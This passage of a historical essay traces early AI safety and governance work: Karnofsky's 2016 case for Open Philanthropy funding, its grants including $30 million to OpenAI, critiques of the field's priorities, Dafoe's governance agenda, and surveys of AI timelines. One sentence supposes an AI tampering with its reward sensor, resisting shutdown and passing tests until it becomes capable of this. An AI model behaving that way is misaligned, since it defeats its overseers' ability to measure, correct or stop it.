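Surveys of experts were compatible with Karnofsky's estimate, but he gave them little weight because the experts seemed to be answering off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three fairly junior AI researchers who were close friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three others listed the kinds of reasoning that AI still could not reproduce. The list did not look especially long, and no item clearly needed many major breakthroughs or decades of trial and error. Karnofsky thought that one to three more advances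 as general as deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, might be enough.

Karnofsky makes the other part of the argument in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he applies Open Philanthropy's three criteria for choosing a cause.

The first is importance. Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm, but thought it could cause a global catastrophe through misuse or an accident. An authoritarian government, for example, might use AI to develop an extremely powerful technology. An accident might happen if a system that learns by maximising a reward discovered that it could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then tried to stop anyone from shutting it down. The system could pass every test if it became capable of this only later. He thought a catastrophic accident unlikely overall, but the stakes were so high that he considered the cause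 an outlier in importance, even after discounting for a 10% chance that it would matter within 20 years.

This can look like Pascal's mugging, an argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous stake to justify almost anything. Karnofsky, who had criticised such arguments, replied that 10% is not tiny and that he had reached it through an investigation that could have produced a lower number.

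On neglectedness, he found few organisations working on these risks and no private funder as large as Musk, who had turned his attention to OpenAI. He particularly wanted institutions with policy expertise to work out how governments and companies should react in different scenarios.

Tractability worried him most, because transformative AI might be more than a century away and early work might be irrelevant to it. But he argued that there were already technical problems worth solving, and that philanthropy was well suited to supporting a field for years before it produced results. Even if the first projects failed, they would train people who might be needed later.

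He was more cautious about policy. He thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, because it could slow down useful systems or drive research underground or abroad. People paid to discuss misuse would have an incentive to attract attention, which could lead to such regulation. But he thought premature regulation was already a risk, so he was willing to fund credible analysis of when governments should intervene, even if the answer for the foreseeable future was that they shouldn't.

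Karnofsky also worried that he was in an echo chamber, with his closest advisers and the effective altruism movement reinforcing his views. To check, Open Philanthropy looked for sceptics among AI researchers it did not know well. It requested 35 conversations and had held 25 when he wrote. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, and most of the researchers seemed generally supportive. This was only mildly reassuring, because most of them had not thought much about the subject and a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be highly sceptical declined to talk.

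The 20-year window closes in 2036. By December 2026, halfway through it, AI had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics and was doing a growing share of the research at the laboratories that build it. It had not replaced most workers or produced a change as large as the industrial revolution, so it had not clearly met either definition. But "at least 10%" now looks cautious. This progress counts against people who thought the possibility too remote to prepare for. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher whom Karnofsky quotes, had compared working on the danger of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The progress can't prove that the original probability was right, and Karnofsky's estimate was only a lower bound.

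### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy's early grants for strategy and policy were modest. In 2016 it gave about $277,000 to George Mason University for the economist Robin Hanson to analyse scenarios for future AI, and $199,000 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, for work on AI policy. In 2017 it gave about $2 million to FHI in general support and about $299,000 to Yale for Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI.

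Technical work attracted larger sums. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records a grant of $3.75 million over three years. Even a $100,000 grant to FLI in May 2017 was mainly for a new technical research competition, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — General Support* (2017).

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates spending by organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from AI. It uses "AI safety" for the whole field, including strategy:

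| Year | Whole field | AI strategy | Strategy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | $0.80 million | 46% |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | $0.93 million | 28% |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | $1.50 million | 23% |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | $2.14 million | 20% |

Spending on strategy grew every year, but its share of the total fell by more than half. The analysis suggests that a career path is easier to specify and improve for technical researchers than for strategists. The figures are rough because they include guesses about companies' spending and leave out near-term AI policy. The text puts the growth of strategy budgets in 2016 at about 20%, but its breakdown implies about 60%.

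In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a much larger grant, $30 million over three years to OpenAI. The $10 million a year nearly equalled the forecast for the entire field. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived early, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that only studied the risks.

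Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant to OpenAI was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the money could not mean much to OpenAI, whose backers had pledged $1 billion, and that OpenAI's real gain was an endorsement. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

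The prediction about OpenAI's importance was correct. It is much harder to tell whether the board seat made OpenAI safer. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the in-depth review it planned for the end of the grant. If Hoffman was right about the endorsement, the grant may also have helped a leading competitor in the race the field wanted to prevent.

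### Objections about present harms and concentrated funding

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made the best-known case against the field's priorities in *There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research*, published in *Nature* in October 2016. Calo, a law professor, had spoken at the Puerto Rico meeting. He and Crawford argued that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from systems already in use in hospitals, courts and police departments, and that there was no agreed method for assessing those systems' effects. One program for predicting complications from pneumonia would have sent patients with asthma home, although they were at extreme risk. Hospitals routinely put such patients in intensive care, so the program's data contained few bad outcomes. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study a system's effects on everyone it touches, from design through to use.

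Their examples challenge Karnofsky's view, published five months earlier, that existing AI posed few risks. They also challenge his case against regulation, since a defendant with a wrong risk score needs a remedy now.

A defender can point out that FLI paid for work on liability, weapons and jobs, and that the field was far too small to deprive anyone else of funding. Karnofsky's criterion of neglectedness also gives a reason to specialise, and AI Impacts noted that many people from outside the field were already moving into near-term policy. These replies address concerns about money better than concerns about attention, and Crawford and Calo were mainly worried about attention. A few famous people talking about superintelligence can draw news coverage away from the software a court uses without spending any money. But the two concerns can share methods. For example, learning how to monitor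 a hospital's system after its release is useful for more powerful systems too.

The other objection is that a few funders shaped what the field believed. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, *First Monday*, 2024) describes a community whose online forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. Someone can encounter the ideas on a forum, be advised to work on them, win a grant from a funder who agrees with them, and produce research that the next newcomer reads. Agreement within such a community is weaker evidence for its ideas than agreement among people who reached them independently.

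The early history offers plenty of evidence for this. Daniel Dewey worked at FHI, helped run FLI's grant competition and then managed AI grants at Open Philanthropy. Amodei sat on the competition's review panel, advised Karnofsky on when transformative AI might arrive, and worked at OpenAI when it received its $30 million. Funding also remained concentrated. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that Open Philanthropy provided $63.6 million for AI safety in 2024, compared with $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances.

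New fields often depend on a few patrons, and in 2016 hardly anyone else was offering to fund this one. Karnofsky himself named the echo chamber as a risk and looked for critics. The source of an idea also doesn't settle whether it is true, and his friends' forecast about AI has held up better than the confident dismissals of the time. But that doesn't mean the same circle was right about how to govern AI. When Karnofsky judged that regulation would probably be unhelpful, two of his three closest technical advisers worked at Google, which had an interest in whether AI was regulated.

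## How AI governance got its name, its research agenda and its first policy jobs

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to Yale went to a small group around Allan Dafoe, who had written the paper on policy desiderata with Bostrom and Flynn. Dafoe had previously studied the causes of war. In a talk that year at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, in Boston, he pointed out that the two world wars caused most of the deaths in the available data on violent conflict. A researcher who studied only typical wars would therefore miss most of the harm, and he thought the same was true of research on AI.

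### Dafoe's research groups

Sources date the field's main research centre, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), to 2016, 2017, 2018 or 2021, each of which marks a stage in its formation. Dafoe started the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale in 2016 and set up the Governance of AI Program at FHI when he joined it in 2017. He founded GovAI within FHI in 2018, and it became an independent non-profit in 2021. GovAI describes itself as the successor to both earlier groups.

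Dafoe wrote the first draft of the research agenda in July 2017 and published version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. Sandberg dates both the programme and the agenda to 2017, when he thinks the field acquired "a name, a plan, and a home", though the plan was still unpublished.

Dafoe's team, GovAI, became the largest at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which had about 40 staff at its peak. But FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and needed its approval to hire, and GovAI left to escape the faculty's restrictions. The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who admits that his history is not unbiased, blames bureaucracy. One administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant paid into FHI's account after the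 funder and the university had both approved it.

### From AI strategy to AI governance

In Boston, Dafoe still called the field AI strategy. Governance was one of its topics, along with arms races and the military uses and economic effects of AI. Governance covered questions as small as how to regulate software that helps judges decide sentences, and as large as what voting rule an organisation should use to decide whether to release a superintelligence.

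By December Dafoe was using "governance" for the whole subject. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, his slides for machine learning researchers at the NIPS conference, he defined the AI governance problem as "devising global norms, policies, and institutions" to ensure that people develop and use advanced AI beneficially. He kept this definition in the published agenda.

The change was still in progress in September 2017, between the two talks, when Flynn (2017) published *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* on the EA Forum. The post quotes a draft by Dafoe that divides AI strategy into four clusters and compares them to the work of building a city. In this analogy, the technical landscape covers inputs and constraints, such as the price and strength of steel. Politics covers the conflicting motives of developers, residents and businesses. Governance means drawing up the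 best master plan, and policy means writing the actual rules for building the city.

| Source | Name of the field | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Draft quoted by Flynn, September 2017 | AI strategy | Technical landscape, AI politics, AI governance, AI policy |
| Dafoe's slides, December 2017 | AI governance | Technical landscape, AI politics, AI governance |
| Dafoe's agenda, August 2018 | AI governance | Technical landscape, AI politics, AI ideal governance |

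The field's name changed from "AI strategy" to "AI governance", but its subject changed less. The agenda defines AI governance as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems. Flynn had defined AI strategy in almost the same words, which he credited to Dafoe and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. "Governance" may have been easier to explain to political scientists and lawyers, who already studied the governance of other things.

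The policy cluster was a bigger loss, because it included writing rules that somebody could adopt. Dafoe does not explain why he dropped it, but the decision fits a view common among his colleagues that nobody yet knew enough to write such rules.

### The risks in the agenda

Dafoe asks readers to imagine that a leading laboratory expects, with a big push, to achieve superhuman abilities in strategically important areas within 6 to 24 months. These might include hacking, persuasion, military strategy or AI research itself. Nobody knows which ability will come first or how hard it will be to make the systems safe. The AI governance problem is to prepare for this situation and for the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI. The agenda names four sources of catastrophic risk:

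- Robust totalitarianism. Lie detection, autonomous weapons and constant surveillance could shift power from the public to leaders, and make a dictatorship very hard to remove.
- War between great powers, possibly nuclear. A state might attack first because AI had given it an advantage or was about to give one to its rival, or a crisis might escalate faster than people could manage.
- Superhuman systems whose goals do not fully match human values. Dafoe thinks this risk is much greater if laboratories and countries are racing.
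- The erosion of values by competition. Even without a disaster, everyone might repeatedly give up some of what they care about to avoid falling behind.

In each case, most of the harm falls on people other than those who take the risk, and it can reach other countries and later generations. Dafoe concludes that good institutions are nearly both necessary and sufficient to deal with these risks. Without such institutions, he thinks, dealing with the risks may take a "technical miracle".

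This is a strong claim, and for the third risk it depends on how hard AI safety is. The Dafoe slides set out a range of possibilities. Engineers might have to solve safety anyway to make a system work, in which case institutions would add little. Safety might add between 10% and 1,000% to the cost of development. A developer could perhaps bear the lower cost alone, but would be very unlikely to accept the higher one unless its rivals did too. Or safety might be nearly impossible, like landing on the moon without having tested a rocket. In that case, an agreement that allowed an extra year or two for testing would not be enough.

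In Boston, Dafoe focused mostly on a middle possibility, that safety is manageable if developers have about two years to test a finished system and almost impossible if they don't. Governance matters most in this case because institutions can give developers that time. When an audience member asked why humanity shouldn't refrain from building such systems, he replied that AI had enormous benefits and that stopping it was politically infeasible. Researchers have become more open to the idea. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Their support removes one reason for thinking a halt impossible, though it does not make one feasible.

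### Brundage's definitions

Brundage treated AI strategy as part of AI policy, the reverse of Dafoe's draft. In mid-2017 he wrote a careers guide for 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good through their work. *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* defines AI policy as the analysis and practice of society's decisions about AI, including those that companies make. It defines AI strategy as the part of policy that deals with big-picture questions, such as whether many people or only a few should have advanced AI.

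Brundage also distinguished short-term from long-term AI policy. Short-term policy deals with problems that society already faces, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian. Long-term policy deals with problems that arise only with much more advanced AI or become much worse with it, such as a conflict between states over superintelligence. He estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy concerned highly capable future systems.

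The distinction between short-term and long-term issues is more useful for identifying neglected research than for deciding what a government should do, as autonomous weapons show. Armies were already developing them, and Brundage lists the US officials who would shape the rules, so they look like a short-term issue. But he also asks whether cheap versions could reach private citizens, and whether an arms race in them could destabilise relations between states. Dafoe's agenda includes them among the possible tools of a lasting dictatorship. A treaty limiting them might reduce all these dangers, or it might drive development underground and towards less responsible groups. Anyone negotiating it would have to consider both the short and the long term. Brundage accepted that the distinction was not very solid.

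### What machine learning researchers expected

How much the long term mattered depended on when advanced AI would arrive. Dafoe and his Yale colleague Baobao Zhang helped Katja Grace survey machine learning researchers about this. The survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), went to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, to avoid attracting only people with strong views.

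The main question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three points linking a probability to a date. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. Grace repeated the survey in 2022 and, with 2,778 respondents, in 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the results:

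| Survey | 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance | 50% chance that machines can do all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The last two columns describe nearly the same event, yet the answers differ by about 70 years or more. Wording also mattered in 2023, when people asked to name a year for a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while people asked to give probabilities for fixed years implied 34. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, compared with 74 for those from North America. These differences suggest that few respondents had a settled forecast.

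Respondents to the 2016 survey expected it to take about 43 years for AI to prove publishable theorems routinely. In 2023, respondents expected it to take 22. The 2016 group was too optimistic about housework. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant in under six years, but respondents in 2023 were still predicting it. The 2016 group also expected machines to replace surgeons decades before AI researchers, whose jobs they thought would last another 80 to 124 years, depending on where the respondent had studied. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now forecast that an AI system able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. That forecast may also be wrong, but it would have to be off by most of a century for the 2016 forecast to be right.

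Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts were still expecting too little, though they did better than the general public and people with strong records in predicting geopolitics. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and they overestimated progress slightly.

Dafoe's argument required only a substantial chance of advanced AI within a decade or two, so it didn't depend on the 2016 forecast being accurate. He warned in the agenda that the figures were not especially reliable. He was less careful in Boston about another result. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Dafoe described this as an industry admitting to a 5% chance of extinction, although the category also includes catastrophes that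 people would survive.

Many respondents were concerned about advanced AI but did not consider the problem urgent. Grace and colleagues showed them an argument by Stuart Russell about the dangers of highly advanced AI. About 70% thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but only 8% thought working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in the field, and 63% thought it less valuable. On a separate question, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, so many apparently supported this research without considering it more valuable than other work in the field.

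### The first policy jobs

Few people were working on AI governance. Brundage had worked on energy policy in Washington and was still finishing his doctorate at Arizona State University when he joined FHI. *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview from June of that year, describes his research on openness and the misuse of AI, and the report he was writing on the malicious-use workshop. He wanted to know what people could already do with AI, or would soon be able to do, so that governments and companies could prepare. He did not try to predict when things would happen.

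Flynn came to FHI around 2015 on a three-week contract as a temporary office manager, flying from the United States on four days' notice. By September 2017 he managed its AI strategy programme and had been its main recruiter for over a year. FHI needed to fill four administrative posts within months, and he thought the shortage of managers was slowing the research.

Companies were hiring too. OpenAI recruited Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, in 2016 to work on strategy and communications, and he later led its policy work. DeepMind announced DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit on the social effects of AI, in October 2017. People in such jobs worked for the companies whose behaviour they might need to restrain. Brundage told Wiblin that they did much the same work as he did, but could see more directly what AI was becoming able to do.

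Several large technology companies had founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to discuss good practice, and it had recently admitted non-profits, including FHI. Dafoe called it "the site for governance today", though Brundage was unsure whether it would do much research of its own. Muehlhauser and Helen Toner worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, had started a programme on AI and global security.

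Brundage's guide gives a "nearly comprehensive" list of eight places to do long-term policy research: GovAI, the two Cambridge centres (as one entry), DeepMind, Google Brain, OpenAI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Center for a New American Security and Harvard's Belfer Center. GovAI did not exist in 2017, so the guide must have been edited later, and the original list may have differed. The edited list recommends DeepMind and OpenAI only for certain kinds of work, such as safety and policy.

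### Acting or waiting

Flynn thought most people who wanted to join the field should not expect to contribute directly yet. It first needed what he called disentanglement research, which clarifies questions in an area whose concepts and methods are still undefined. His colleague Ben Garfinkel gave the example of classifying the ways AI might develop. It might improve steadily, as machinery did in the industrial revolution, or jump suddenly to far beyond human ability. With a good classification, researchers could say that a policy would help in some scenarios and do harm in others, or at least disagree clearly about it.

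Until then Flynn wanted to avoid proposing concrete policies. He did not know whether governments should tighten intellectual property law for machine learning, build national AI laboratories or make developers strictly liable for accidents. A mistake could be hard to undo, since legislators rarely reverse a law they have just adopted, and an arms race is easier to start than to stop. He was confident in only three recommendations to governments: fund safety research, commit to a common good principle and avoid arms races. More tentatively, he suggested joint research projects between governments, in neutral countries and with open membership. Brundage doubted this idea, because a big new project could leak information and politicise the issue. Governments might instead subsidise existing developers that agreed to inspections.

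The most detailed reply came from a commenter who claimed inside knowledge of Washington. China had published a national AI plan that July, the Russian president had just spoken about AI's strategic importance, and think tanks were setting up AI programmes. The commenter argued that if the field's researchers stayed silent, governments would make policy anyway, advised by people who had thought about it less and who would gain the reputation and contacts that bring influence later. Because first impressions were especially important, the commenter wanted officials to think of AI as a safety problem before they thought of it as a source of military advantage. The commenter added that early mistakes might even be useful if they were reversible and taught researchers something while the stakes were low.

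Another commenter questioned the method, arguing that ten clever outsiders who tried to work out from first principles how the medical profession operates would produce nonsense that an experienced doctor could refute in minutes. If AI strategy depends on how governments and companies behave, the commenter argued, its researchers should spend time inside them. Someone else asked whether the bottleneck would ever clear.

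The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in 2016, before China's plan, and Brundage thought it the best written of the official reports. He singled out for scrutiny its claim that the right policy today is the same whatever period one cares about. If that were true, a separate field of long-term AI policy would have had little to offer officials. Brundage took a position between Flynn and the critics. He told Wiblin that governments should hire people who understood AI, but he did not want them to rush into leading its development, because that could worsen an arms race. He also sketched a bargain in which developers would accept safety monitoring in return for access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power, though he admitted it needed much more work.

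Flynn has since marked his post "No longer endorsed", without saying which parts he rejects. By 2020 he had co-written a concrete proposal, the windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to share extreme profits widely. Later events supported his critic's view on timing. Governments did not wait for the strategic picture to become clear, and many officials in Washington came to see AI as a race with China, the first impression the critic had hoped to prevent. It is much less certain that a few dozen researchers could have prevented it by speaking sooner. They had little to propose, and Brundage had warned that talking to officials about AI's strategic importance could itself encourage a race.

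Flynn's practical advice has held up better than his case for waiting. He told people to build expertise and find influential positions, especially in the US government, and former GovAI researchers now work in governments and at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. GovAI's research has moved towards the cluster that Dafoe dropped, and now covers how companies should decide whether to release a system, which regulatory tools governments can use, how states can cooperate, and who should have access to computing power.
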